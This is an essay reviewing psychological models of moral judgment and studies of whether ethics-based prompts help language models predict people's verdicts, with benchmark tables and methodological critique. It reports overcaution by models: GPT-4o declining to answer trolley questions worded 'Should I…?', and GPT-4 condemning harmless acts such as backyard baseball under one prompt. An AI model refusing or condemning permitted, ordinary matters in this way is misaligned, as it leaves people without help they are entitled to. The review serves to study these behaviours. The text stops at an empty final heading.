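People accept many exceptions to moral rules, including rules they endorse. For example, they let a pilot skip the security queue and someone who is about to be sick use the bathroom first. Several psychologists have tried to work out how people decide which exceptions to accept, including in situations that are new to them.

One way to judge an act is to ask "What if everyone did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied this reasoning in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*. In one of their stories, a man who fishes in a shared lake wants to use a powerful new hook. A single hook does no damage, but if many people used one, the fish would die out. Participants found his act less acceptable when many others would have liked to use the hook than when few would, even though he was the only one to use it. A model based only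 on actual results can't explain this difference. Children's judgments showed a similar pattern.

The simplest version of this model needs the number n of people who would want to do the same thing and the value V of the result. If V(n), the result when all of them do it, is much worse than V(0), the result when none do, the act is wrong. In a prompt, this becomes two questions: who else would want to do this, and what would happen if they all did? For example, if one flatmate wanted a discount for one day away, the cost to the others would be trivial, but if everyone claimed one for every night out, they would have to record each absence and recalculate what everyone owed.

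Other studies vary the rule's purpose and the people affected. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 403 people about queues at a deli, a bathroom, an airport and a classroom. Their stories varied how long the queue-jumper would delay the others, how badly off the person would be without jumping, and whether jumping defeated the purpose of the queue. For example, someone who waited and received the wrong sandwich has already taken a turn.

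In an earlier study, people judged scenarios in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and the damage from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Many people thought it was acceptable for Hank to paint the mailbox for $1 million, especially if he shared the money. The neighbour hadn't agreed, but presumably would have.

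*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) combined the queue and property cases with new ones about a summer camp that bans cannonballing into the pool. In the resulting test, MoralExceptQA, a language model must say whether most people would accept breaking the rule in each of 148 short cases. Only 5% of 86 people thought a traveller with three hours until departure could skip the airport queue, while 88% thought a diabetic who urgently needed sugar could skip the queue at a deli. In a pool case, 70% thought a child could cannonball to escape a bee. All the participants lived in the United States.

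Jin and colleagues also wrote MoralCoT, a prompt based on how they think people handle exceptions to rules. The model answers a series of questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act defeats that purpose, and who would gain or lose by it. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt, and the last question is whether breaking the rule is OK, taking everything into account. The steps Jin and colleagues describe don't include a question about what would happen if everyone did the same, so the prompt doesn't test universalisation.

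They ran MoralCoT on InstructGPT, a leading model in 2022, and compared it with the same model answering directly. They also tested Delphi++, a model trained on more than 1.7 million moral judgments. F1 here is the average of the scores for the two answers, weighted by how common each answer is.

| Predictor (2022) | F1, all cases | Accuracy, all cases | F1, queues | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
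| Always "not OK" | 46.0 | 60.8 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2 | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT, direct question | 53.9 | 64.4 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

MoralCoT improved F1 by more than 10 points but accuracy by less than 2. When asked directly, InstructGPT rejected nearly every exception, and rejecting all of them is right 61% of the time. With MoralCoT, it accepted more of the exceptions that people accept, but also more of those that people reject. Almost all the improvement came from the queue cases. On property damage, always answering "not OK" did just as well as MoralCoT.

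MoralCoT was no better than the direct question at predicting how many people would accept an exception. Both had an average error of 38 percentage points, but MoralCoT's cross-entropy was twice as high (3.20 compared with 1.59). The prompt seems to have made the model more confident without making it better calibrated.

It is also unclear whether the psychology produced the improvement. InstructGPT scored 36.6 when asked about the purpose of the rule, below the 41.5 for random guessing. It did better when asked who would lose (55.0) and who would benefit (44.2). Purpose is central to the account behind MoralCoT, so the model is unlikely to have followed that account closely. The main comparison also lacks a prompt that asks for analysis without these particular questions.

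Later models have scored much higher than this. In Kwon and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 83.2 when asked directly about similar cases. If F1 scores from the two studies are comparable, changing the model helped about three times as much as changing the prompt. MoralCoT might still help a newer model, but its advantage over InstructGPT was measured in 2022 and can't be added to GPT-4's score.

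### Consequences, norms and inaction

In Joshua Greene's dual-process model, automatic emotional reactions against causing harm lead people to deontological judgments, while slower, controlled reasoning about harms and benefits leads them to utilitarian ones. The model predicts how judgments change with circumstances, for example that time pressure makes people less utilitarian. To predict judgments of a particular case, a researcher would have to add something, such as ratings of how upsetting the act is and how much good it does.

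Trolley problems are a poor test of this model because different motives can lead to the same answer. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care a lot about the five people on the track or very little about the man. Someone who wouldn't push him may be following a norm against killing or may prefer not to get involved.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research with the CNI model, which separates three influences on moral judgments: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers estimate them from four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director could give a student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to go home for treatment.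 A norm requires the director to let her out, but doing so risks spreading the virus. Within each pair, the virus kills children and the elderly in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

The model assumes that consequences determine the response with probability C. If they don't, norms determine it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I. The probability of choosing to act is then:

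| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| A norm requires acting | 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

For a group with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, the model predicts that 44% and 14% would act in the top row, and 79% and 49% in the bottom row. The difference within each row is 30 percentage points, which equals C. If the two differences in real data were far apart, the model would fit badly. Gawronski and Ng report that the fit has been adequate in most studies.

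Separating the three parameters has corrected some misleading results. People high in psychopathy give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems, but analysis with the CNI model shows that they are less sensitive to consequences, less sensitive to norms and less inclined towards inaction. The results also only partly fit Greene's model. People who reflect more are more sensitive to consequences, as he would expect, but their sensitivity to norms increases even more.

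Results also depend on whether researchers ask what is acceptable or what someone would do. When people judge an act, they are more sensitive to norms and less inclined towards inaction than when they decide whether to do it themselves. A dataset of choices, such as UniMoral, may therefore make norms look less important than a dataset of acceptability judgments would.

The model still cannot predict the verdict on a new case. With the parameters above, it gives 44% for every dilemma in which a norm forbids acting but acting does more good than harm. Diverting the trolley and pushing the man off the footbridge both fit that description, yet most people accept the first and reject the second. Fitting separate parameters to each dilemma would capture the difference, but it would require the answers the researcher is trying to predict.

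Someone also has to decide which of the four types a new case belongs to. Critics of the CNI model found that participants often disagreed with the researchers' classification. Gawronski and Ng reply that the parameters describe patterns in people's responses, whether or not people consciously think about consequences or norms. This is a fair defence of the model as a way of measuring responses, but it doesn't help classify the internet bill.

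The model is better suited to predicting differences between people. Scores for C and N were fairly stable over a month, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but the score for I was much less stable (0.41). Someone's scores could help a researcher guess whether that person will be more or less willing than average to sacrifice one life for several.

### Factors from experiments

Psychologists have also identified features of moral dilemmas that reliably change people's answers, though they don't necessarily have one theory that explains them all. *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) confirmed four of these features. People were more willing to cause harm if it didn't involve personal force, if it would also save their own life, if the victim would have died anyway, and if the harm was a side effect rather than the means of saving others.

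For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive-science papers and had experts label the factors in each. Most of the stories are about causation, such as which of two children broke a merry-go-round horse. Only 62, from four papers, are about whether an act was morally permissible. In one, a teenager is about to accidentally blow up a building, killing himself and a crowd of spectators, and the only way to stop him is to kill him by dropping a cinderblock on his head. The killing involves personal force and is a means of saving others, but he would have died anyway. Nie and colleagues collected 25 answers for each story, and 72% of respondents to this one said the killing was permissible.

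Nie and colleagues calculated the effect of a factor, for people and for language models, as the share of "yes" answers to stories with the factor minus the share to stories without it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the only models that, like people, were less accepting of personal force. No model was clearly more accepting of harm as a side effect. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1 made much more allowance for inevitable harm than the other models did. People were more accepting of harm that also saved the person acting, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to be less accepting of it.

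GPT-4 had the highest agreement with people on the moral stories, at 41.9%, when the possible labels were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored higher, at 46.8%, because people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories. GPT-4 did better on the stories with a clear majority, where it scored 0.74 for ranking permissible acts above impermissible ones. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

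Nie and colleagues also used an automatic search to find a better prompt for an older model, GPT-3.5. For the moral stories, the search found "James is a consequentialist", which raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%. But the score for ranking the clear cases fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance, so the higher agreement may not support consequentialism as a description of people. The prompt may have moved the model's answers closer to the middle, which would raise agreement on a dataset with so many ambiguous stories.

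A researcher could predict people's judgments of a new dilemma by adding up the effects of whichever factors are present. A language model might label the factors, although the best one in this study identified the moral factors correctly only 70.9% of the time. The larger limitation is that the factors, such as personal force, come from stories about killing some people to save others, so they are almost no help in predicting judgments of the internet bill.

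### What makes a model descriptive

Several of these psychological models resemble ethical theories. Universalisation is similar to Kant's test for principles, but in this model people judge an act by how bad the results would be if everyone did it, rather than by whether they could consistently will that everyone do it. The model may therefore be closer to rule utilitarianism.

Schein and Gray trace the importance of harm to philosophers including the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. But they say that people rarely calculate total costs and benefits when they perceive harm, and that the deontological reaction against killing one person to save five may have more to do with harm than the utilitarian answer does. MoralCoT draws on contractualism, which grounds morality in agreement. Even C and N in the CNI model have obvious counterparts in utilitarianism and deontology.

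The prompts overlap as well. On the ETHICS cases written for particular theories, GPT-4 did better with the three-step TDM prompt than with the plain prompt on deontology (72.5%) and utilitarianism (74.9%), but worse on justice (70.5%). Questions about norms and harm evidently help GPT-4 answer questions about duties and pleasantness.

A model is therefore descriptive because of how its supporters justify it, not because of what it contains. If most people accepted an act that fails the universalisation test, a psychologist would have to revise the model, whereas a Kantian could reply that most people are wrong. A prompt based on either the psychological model or the Kantian theory could include the instruction "consider what would happen if everyone did this", and a language model would give the same answers.

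## Results of ethical and psychological prompts on the same cases

Between July and December 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested ethical and psychological prompts on the same everyday cases. They randomly drew 1,000 cases from each of three test sets: the normal and hard sets in the commonsense part of ETHICS, and their filtered version of Social-Chem-101. GPT-4 judged the cases with a plain prompt, with prompts for justice, deontology and utilitarianism, and with two versions of the TDM prompt. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the datasets' labels, averaged over the three sets.

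| Prompt (GPT-4, 2023) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 76.0 |
| TDM, general | 84.7 |
| TDM, naming an English-speaking community | 88.9 |
| Deontology | 88.9 |
| Justice | 89.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 91.0 |

Every prompt that called for an analysis scored 8.7 to 15.0 points higher than the plain prompt. The four best prompts scored within 2.1 points of one another, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which theory GPT-4 used.

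The top score is also only weak evidence that people judge as utilitarians do. A model that followed the utilitarian instruction literally would consider only one person's pleasure, so it would approve of many thefts, since shoplifting may well be pleasant for the shoplifter. But GPT-4 identified about 95% of the acts that people had labelled wrong. It probably interpreted the instruction more broadly than its wording, or relied on its own moral judgment.

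The general TDM prompt did not improve the overall accuracy of Llama 2, a weaker model. It flagged 81% of the acts labelled as wrong, up from 57%, but also flagged many more acceptable ones. The paper reports an average accuracy of 70.4%, but the three scores behind that figure average 68.3%, the same as with the plain prompt.

### Results by dataset

The next table gives accuracy for each test set, with recall in brackets. Recall is the share of acts labelled as wrong that the model also classified as wrong.

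| Prompt | ETHICS, normal | ETHICS, hard | Social-Chem-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.2 (97.7) | 79.9 (97.7) | 63.8 (67.6) |
| TDM, general | 87.4 (99.8) | 82.2 (99.6) | 84.6 (96.0) |
| TDM, English-speaking | 94.2 (99.1) | 86.7 (97.8) | 85.8 (95.0) |
| Deontology | 92.7 (99.2) | 91.4 (98.5) | 82.7 (86.9) |
| Justice | 93.0 (99.0) | 91.1 (97.5) | 85.3 (90.1) |
| Utilitarianism | 95.2 (97.7) | 92.5 (97.3) | 85.4 (88.9) |

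The utilitarian prompt did best on both ETHICS sets. On Social-Chem-101, the culture-specific TDM prompt came first, but it led the utilitarian prompt by only 0.4 points, or four cases in a thousand. The general TDM prompt scored below both the justice and utilitarian prompts, and only the deontology prompt was clearly behind. These scores don't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that the TDM prompts "significantly outperform" the ethical ones on this dataset.

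With the culture-specific TDM prompt, GPT-4 had 85.8% accuracy on Social-Chem-101 and 86.8% precision, the share of acts it called wrong that people had also labelled wrong. The paper's introduction mistakenly reports the 86.8% as accuracy, alongside a recall of 95.0%. It also calls TDM the best-performing theory, but utilitarianism had the best average.

Accuracy, precision (P) and recall (R) together also imply how many acts in each sample people had labelled wrong. If w is that share, the errors consist of wrong acts the model missed and acceptable acts it condemned:

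1 − accuracy = w(1 − R) + wR(1 − P)/P.

For the utilitarian prompt on Social-Chem-101, P is 0.912, so 0.146 = w × 0.197 and w, the share of cases labeled "wrong", is about 0.74. The other theory-guided prompts give similar values. Answering "wrong" to every Social-Chem-101 case would therefore have scored about 74%, ten points more than GPT-4 scored with the plain prompt. In the ETHICS samples, w is only about 0.48.

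The plain prompt's accuracy of 63.8% doesn't fit the rest of the table. With w at 0.74, its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 72%. This may be because GPT-4 gave no usable answer in some cases, which could lower accuracy without affecting precision or recall. If so, part of the theory-guided prompts' largest gain came from GPT-4 giving usable answers more often.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was too strict on the normal ETHICS set and too lenient on Social-Chem-101. It labeled about 27% of the acceptable acts in the ETHICS set as unacceptable, and the utilitarian prompt cut this to about 7%. On Social-Chem-101, all the theory-guided prompts raised recall by at least 19 points.

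### Why the TDM prompt condemns more

Nearly any act could upset someone or cause harm, and the TDM prompt has no step for weighing benefits or the likelihood of harm. It also leaves out intention, which is central to TDM, so the results are stronger evidence against this prompt than against the theory.

Condemning too many acts lowers accuracy only slightly on Social-Chem-101, because nearly three acts were labelled wrong for every one labelled acceptable. With the culture-specific TDM prompt, GPT-4 condemned about 45 more of the wrong acts in the sample than with the utilitarian prompt, but also about 40 more of the acceptable ones. It condemned roughly 40% of the acceptable acts with the TDM prompt and 25% with the utilitarian one. If acceptable and wrong acts counted equally, the TDM prompt would score about 78% and the utilitarian prompt about 82%.

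Zhou and colleagues use recall as their main measure because they want to flag problematic conduct. That makes sense for a safeguard, where missing a wrong act may be worse than flagging an acceptable one. But when the goal is to predict people's judgments, both errors count equally.

### What naming a culture adds

Telling GPT-4 to consider the norms of an English-speaking community raised the TDM prompt's accuracy by 6.8 points on the normal ETHICS set, 4.5 on the hard set and 1.2 on Social-Chem-101. On the normal set, precision rose from 79.5% to 90.1% while recall fell by less than a point, so the gain came from fewer false positives.

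In one case, labeled "ok", someone pulls out a phone at the cash register. With the general prompt, GPT-4 judged this unacceptable because it might break a norm against using a phone while dealing with a cashier. With the culture-specific prompt, it replied that people often do this to check messages, find digital coupons or pay.

The result suggests that GPT-4 could describe the raters' norms more accurately when told whose norms mattered. This information is useful for prediction, but any prompt could include it, and only the TDM prompt did. The ethical prompts and the plain prompt might also have improved with it. Another useful test would be to name a different culture. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from a general reminder about ordinary standards, not from matching the raters.

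### Four kinds of error

Zhou and colleagues took 200 cases from each test set and sorted the mismatches into four types. For the everyday cases, they sorted only the mismatches from the general TDM prompt, so the analysis can't explain why utilitarianism scored higher. The percentages are shares of the mismatches in each set.

| Test set | Doubtful label | Missing context | Wrong reasoning | Exaggerated risk |
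|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, normal | 20 | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| ETHICS, hard | 41 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Social-Chem-101 | 43 | 24 | 27 | 6 |

At the error rates in the main test, 200 cases would contain only about 25 to 36 mismatches, so each percentage is based on a small number of cases.

One example in the justice part of ETHICS has a doubtful label. A parent has stopped helping a daughter get ready for school because she was being mean to other children, and this is labeled unjust. GPT-4 argued that the daughter might deserve to lose the help. Zhou and colleagues consider the question open and think some people would find the model's reasoning convincing.

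Some cases leave out context needed to judge them. In one, the speaker says, "I told Sally that Mike was just playing with her." Whether this was kind or malicious depends on what Mike was doing and why the speaker told Sally. GPT-4 tended to be cautious in such cases and reached different conclusions from the annotators.

Zhou and colleagues say that GPT-4 often misidentified whose act it was meant to judge when a case involved several people. For example, in a case where a teacher fails a student for skipping class, it analysed the student's behaviour instead of the teacher's decision.

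**Exaggerated risk.** Someone plays baseball in their grandmother's backyard. GPT-4 called this immoral because people might be irritated, hurt or have their property damaged.

Doubtful labels and missing context are good reasons not to attribute GPT-4's errors to poor moral judgment, but the errors are still failed predictions. The annotators also had only one sentence about Sally and Mike, and they still gave an answer. To predict people well, a model has to fill in the missing facts as they do. Zhou and colleagues were judging whether the dataset or their own method was at fault, so the percentages would have been more convincing if a second group had reviewed the cases without knowing which answer came from GPT-4.

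### Theories combined with value systems

Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 open models, with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters, on four datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model says whether a value supports or opposes an act. For example, "respect for life" is labeled as opposing the mercy killing of an injured animal. GPT-4 produced these labels, and people then checked them. The other datasets were the English part of UniMoral, the hard test set from the deontology part of ETHICS, and 148 cases about queues, property damage and cannonballing, the same kinds of case as in MoralExceptQA.

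All 12 models answered with four prompts. The simplest requested only a verdict. The second requested reasons first but named no theory. The third combined Schwartz's values with care ethics. The fourth, which Chakraborty and colleagues call first-principles reasoning, had the model list the facts, identify the values in conflict, and name the most and least important considerations before deciding. The table shows accuracy averaged across the 12 models.

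| Prompt | Value Kaleidoscope | UniMoral | Rule-breaking cases | ETHICS deontology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68.5 | 63.8 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 62.4 |
| Reasons, no theory | 72.4 | 65.7 | 61.6 | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| Schwartz's values and care ethics | 73.0 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| First principles | 73.8 | 69.3 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

The first-principles prompt did best on all four datasets, although it names no ethical theory. The prompt combining Schwartz's values with care ethics came second on average, but only 0.3 points ahead of the prompt asking for reasons without any theory. On the deontology cases, eight of the 12 models did worse with the values and care ethics than with reasons alone. The paper's regression gives nearly the same results, with gains over the verdict-only prompt of 7.3 points for first principles, 3.7 for the values with care ethics, and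 3.6 for reasons alone.

Only the rule-breaking cases are about whether an act is acceptable. In MoralExceptQA, always answering "not OK" was right 61% of the time. If the same labels apply here, the models' average accuracy was slightly below this baseline with the verdict-only prompt, about equal to it with reasons alone, and six points above it with first principles.

Chakraborty and colleagues chose Schwartz's values and care ethics by testing all 32 pairings of a value system with an ethical theory on two of the models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral-Nemo. This pairing averaged 62.73%, and deontology with moral foundations theory averaged 62.33%. The 0.4-point gap is small relative to the standard deviations of the scores behind each average, which were 6 to 7 points. They describe utilitarianism as one of the more reliable theories to pair with Schwartz's values and with Geert Hofstede's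 cultural dimensions, but do not single it out for high accuracy. They do not highlight any pairing that includes virtue ethics.

These scores can't rank deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, because each is for a theory combined with a value system. Averaging each theory's scores over the four value systems would help a little, but some of the values overlap with some of the theories. For instance, Schwartz's list includes benevolence, which is close to what care ethics emphasises. A value system could raise a theory's score by supplying what the theory lacks, but it could also have no effect if it repeats what the theory already covers.

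The best pairing also had an advantage in the main test, because the researchers had selected it on the same four datasets. The 32 pairings had similar scores, so the top one's lead was probably partly due to chance.

The models also didn't always use care ethics when prompted to. Chakraborty and colleagues print six case studies comparing the four prompts, and the answer to the care ethics prompt applies care ethics in only one of them. The other five answers appeal to duties, consequences or a mixture of principles. The paper also prints some answers from Llama 3.2 that do include a care ethics analysis.

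The prompt that comes closest to testing a theory on its own makes downstream effects the main moral criterion. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with five other reasoning strategies on the same two models, and it performed less consistently than first principles, step-by-step evaluation or considering everyone affected. This conflicts with the utilitarian prompt's success in the GPT-4 test, although the models, cases and instructions were all different.

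### Do theories still help stronger models?

The paper on the 12 open models says in one place that small models benefit more from structured prompts, and in another that large ones do. The measured gains differed little by size. First-principles reasoning raised accuracy over the verdict-only prompt by an average of 7.4 points for small models, 7.0 for medium ones and 6.6 for large ones. But even the large models were weaker than the leading commercial systems of 2025.

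*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of prompt on four stronger models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Its value-grounded prompt follows the approach of Chakraborty and colleagues and combines several ethical frameworks. It also includes a version of first-principles reasoning. On ETHICS, the models judged short everyday cases acceptable or unacceptable. On Scruples, they chose among the five verdicts that Reddit voters use. The table averages accuracy over the four models.

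| Prompt | ETHICS | Scruples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.2 | 47.3 |
| Step by step, no theory | 91.5 | 46.8 |
| Value-grounded | 88.3 | 52.7 |
| First principles | 90.3 | 54.6 |

On ETHICS, all four models did worse with the value-grounded and first-principles prompts than with the plain one. Without any theory in the prompt, GPT-4.1 matched 94.6% of the labels, about the same as GPT-4 with the utilitarian prompt in 2023 on a different sample. The plain prompt left little room for improvement, and the extra analysis seems to have led the models to wrong answers on some cases they got right without it.

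On Scruples, the value-grounded prompt helped all four models, and the first-principles prompt helped all but GPT-4.1. The anecdotes are longer, involve several people, and allow more verdicts, so a structured analysis may be more useful there. But the benefit does not have to come from ethical theory, since assigning the model the role of an ethics professor raised the average to 55.7%, more than either structured prompt did.

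The gain also depended on which value the prompt named. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.6% on Scruples with the plain prompt and 60.7% with the value-grounded prompt. When Thomas and colleagues replaced "conformity" with "self-direction" as the guiding value, the score fell to 54.1%, erasing the gain. This may be because conformity is a better guide to how a large group of Reddit users will vote.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports the most direct test of imposing a theory on newer models. The study used six OpenAI models, four of which (o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini) deliberate before answering. The models judged 100 scenarios in four conditions. They either answered freely or followed four steps (identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from several perspectives, and reach a judgment), and they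 either chose their own ethical approach or had to use one assigned theory. The table gives average accuracy.

| | Own choice of approach | One assigned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Four steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |

Assigning a theory made almost no difference to free-form answers. The four steps improved accuracy by 7.0 points when the models could choose their own approach, but not when they were assigned a theory. Five of the six models showed this pattern.

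One particular theory could still help, because the figures for an assigned theory are averages across five: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement. If utilitarianism helped and another theory hurt, the average could hide both effects. Some of the datasets also suit particular theories. Huang and colleagues used the deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue parts of ETHICS but not the commonsense part, so a model often had to apply one theory to a case written for another. They also used Social-Chem-101 with its original five-point scale, which is harder to match than "wrong" or "not wrong" and helps to explain the low scores.

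When free to choose, the models usually mixed theories. In a larger test with GPT-5 and two open models, the dominant theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time, and 16% to 18% of answers kept the same theory throughout. GPT-5's answers that kept one theory were 6.7 points more accurate than those that changed theory at every step. But GPT-5 may stick to one theory mainly in easy cases, so this gap doesn't show that assigning a theory would help. Assigning theories at random separates the effect of consistency from the difficulty of the case, and when Huang and colleagues made their models stick to an assigned theory, accuracy didn't improve.

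Other recent prompt studies address narrower questions. *One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 open models in six languages, but it told the models to use a named framework, so its results are better suited to comparing languages than to measuring what a theory adds to a plain prompt. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) used trolley-type dilemmas and found that models' answers contradicted their explanations in 14% of cases with a deontological prompt, but in fewer than 6% with a utilitarian or virtue prompt.

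The deontological prompt in *Pull or Not to Pull?* often included a rule against harming innocent people, but the models switched to weighing consequences when the stakes were high. If GPT-4 did something similar in everyday cases, deontology's lower score on Social-Chem-101 may partly reflect how it applied the theory.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers even when the prompt mentions no ethical theory. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated an earlier study of trolley dilemmas with four OpenAI models and several versions of each question. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to give utilitarian answers, but it was mostly refusing to answer questions worded as "Should I…?" When asked "Is it morally permissible…?", all four models gave utilitarian answers to the standard trolley case. Himmelreich concludes that results from a single prompt are unreliable.

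### How much of the gain belongs to the theories

The 2023 results are good evidence that GPT-4 matched everyday moral labels better when it wrote a short guided analysis first. They are much weaker evidence for any one theory, because the utilitarian prompt led the justice prompt by 1.2 points on average, and reordering the answer options or changing the brackets could shift GPT-4's accuracy by about as much. Each theory would need to be tested with several faithful wordings before a gap that small could be attributed to the theories themselves.

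All three ethical prompts did at least as well on average as the better TDM prompt, even though that prompt had the advantage of a hint about the raters, so the results don't favour psychological models over ethical theories. But neither the TDM prompt nor the utilitarian one represented its theory fairly. That test had no virtue ethics prompt, and the later comparisons with a baseline either paired virtue ethics with a value system or averaged it with other theories.

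There is no good evidence that naming a theory in the prompt improves stronger models' predictions of clear-cut judgments. Structured analysis may still help with contested anecdotes, but prompts that name no theory have done as well or better. The newest models in these comparisons with human labels date from 2025, and no published test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

All these scores also measure agreement with a single label, so they don't show how divided people are. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but they follow those preferences almost without exception where people's answers are mixed. A prompt could raise accuracy on majority labels without fixing this problem, or even while making it worse, as MoralCoT seems to have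 done with InstructGPT.

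## Predictors that use no moral theory

In the recent tests, prompts that named no theory predicted people's judgments about as well as prompts that did. A good score for a theory therefore means little unless we compare it with the score of a predictor that uses no theory. The simplest such predictor ignores the case and always gives the most common answer. Stronger ones include a language model with a plain prompt, a model trained on human labels, and a set of features learned from human judgments.

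In this section, "no moral theory" means only that the researcher doesn't supply one. None of the stronger predictors is completely free of theory. Language models are trained on text that includes moral philosophy and many Reddit arguments, and their developers usually train them further on human feedback.

### A model's own verdict and its forecast of people's

A researcher can ask a model for its own verdict on whether it was acceptable for the man in the flat to request the $30, or for a forecast of what share of people would call it acceptable. The answers "yes" and "60%" would be consistent. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the plain prompt asked GPT-4 for a verdict, so the resulting score may understate how well GPT-4 could have predicted people's answers.

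*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much it matters which question a model is asked. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from shoving someone in a hallway to beatings that put the victim in hospital. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered three questions about each scenario: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

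On average, the models' answers favored reporting the crime in more than 90% of cases, both as the right thing to do and as what they would do themselves. The models predicted that people would report it in only about half. When the culprit was a best friend who had burgled a house, o3-mini's answer was that reporting him was right but that people don't, because of loyalty. Closeness to the culprit strongly affected the forecasts but had little effect on the moral verdicts. Using the models' own decisions to stand in for people's would miss most of the effect of friendship.

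However, the forecasts were about what people do, and many people who stay silent about a friend may still think that reporting would be right. To predict moral acceptability judgments, a researcher would need to ask whether most people would *say* it is right to report, which the study didn't do. Its check against human answers was also small, with four annotators and 80 cases. The models' forecasts differed from the annotators' answers by an average of 23 percentage points, but the annotators decided whether each crime should be reported, not whether people do report it.

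### Asking for the spread of opinion

Researchers often estimate how divided people are by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating the answers as a sample of respondents. This tends to work badly because models give nearly the same answer every time. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with asking the model directly for the spread of people's answers. In the study, 727 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, rated 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

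In one direct method, the model estimates the share of people who would choose each point on the scale. In another, it estimates the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers build a bell-shaped distribution from them, cut off at the ends of the scale. A third method averages the two resulting distributions. One measure of error is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |sₖ − pₖ|,

where sₖ is the actual share of people who gave answer k and pₖ is the predicted share. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. If 60% of people accept the request for $30 and a model says "acceptable" every time, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

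| Method | Average of four models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same question 500 times | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Share for each answer | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two direct methods | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Estimating the shares halved the error for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Weaker models had more trouble with that format, and Qwen-3-32B produced usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Another measure, earth mover's distance, also accounts for how far answers are misplaced along the scale. On that measure, estimated shares did slightly worse on average than repeated questioning (1.32 compared with 1.22), and estimating the mean and standard deviation did better than both (0.80).

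With the repeated prompt, the model had to give its own rating, while with the direct prompts it had to say how human participants had answered. This difference could account for some of the improvement.

A second dataset helps separate the two explanations. It contains 36 survey questions about family values from 32 countries, published after the tested models' training data ended. Here the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so every method asked the model to predict people's answers. GPT-4.1's distance from the pooled answers still fell from 0.52 with repeated questioning to 0.13 with estimated shares. Llama 3.3's distance fell from 0.55 to 0.24. Giving Llama real participants' demographic details and having it answer for each one produced a distance of 0.37, better than repeated questioning but worse than asking for the shares.

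Dillion and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of their predictions were reliable. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the real values, so they gave some indication of where people would disagree. Its stated confidence in its own rating had almost no relationship to the size of its error (−0.02), so researchers would do better to use its estimates of disagreement.

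The researchers also responded to an earlier finding that models do much worse on reworded moral scenarios. Some of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one in which a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Participants found these scenarios more confusing and disagreed more about them. After the researchers adjusted for confusion and disagreement, the models' extra error was no longer statistically significant. On 72 new scenarios that changed the meaning but stayed coherent, the models' errors were not detectably larger than on the originals.

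### Training on human labels

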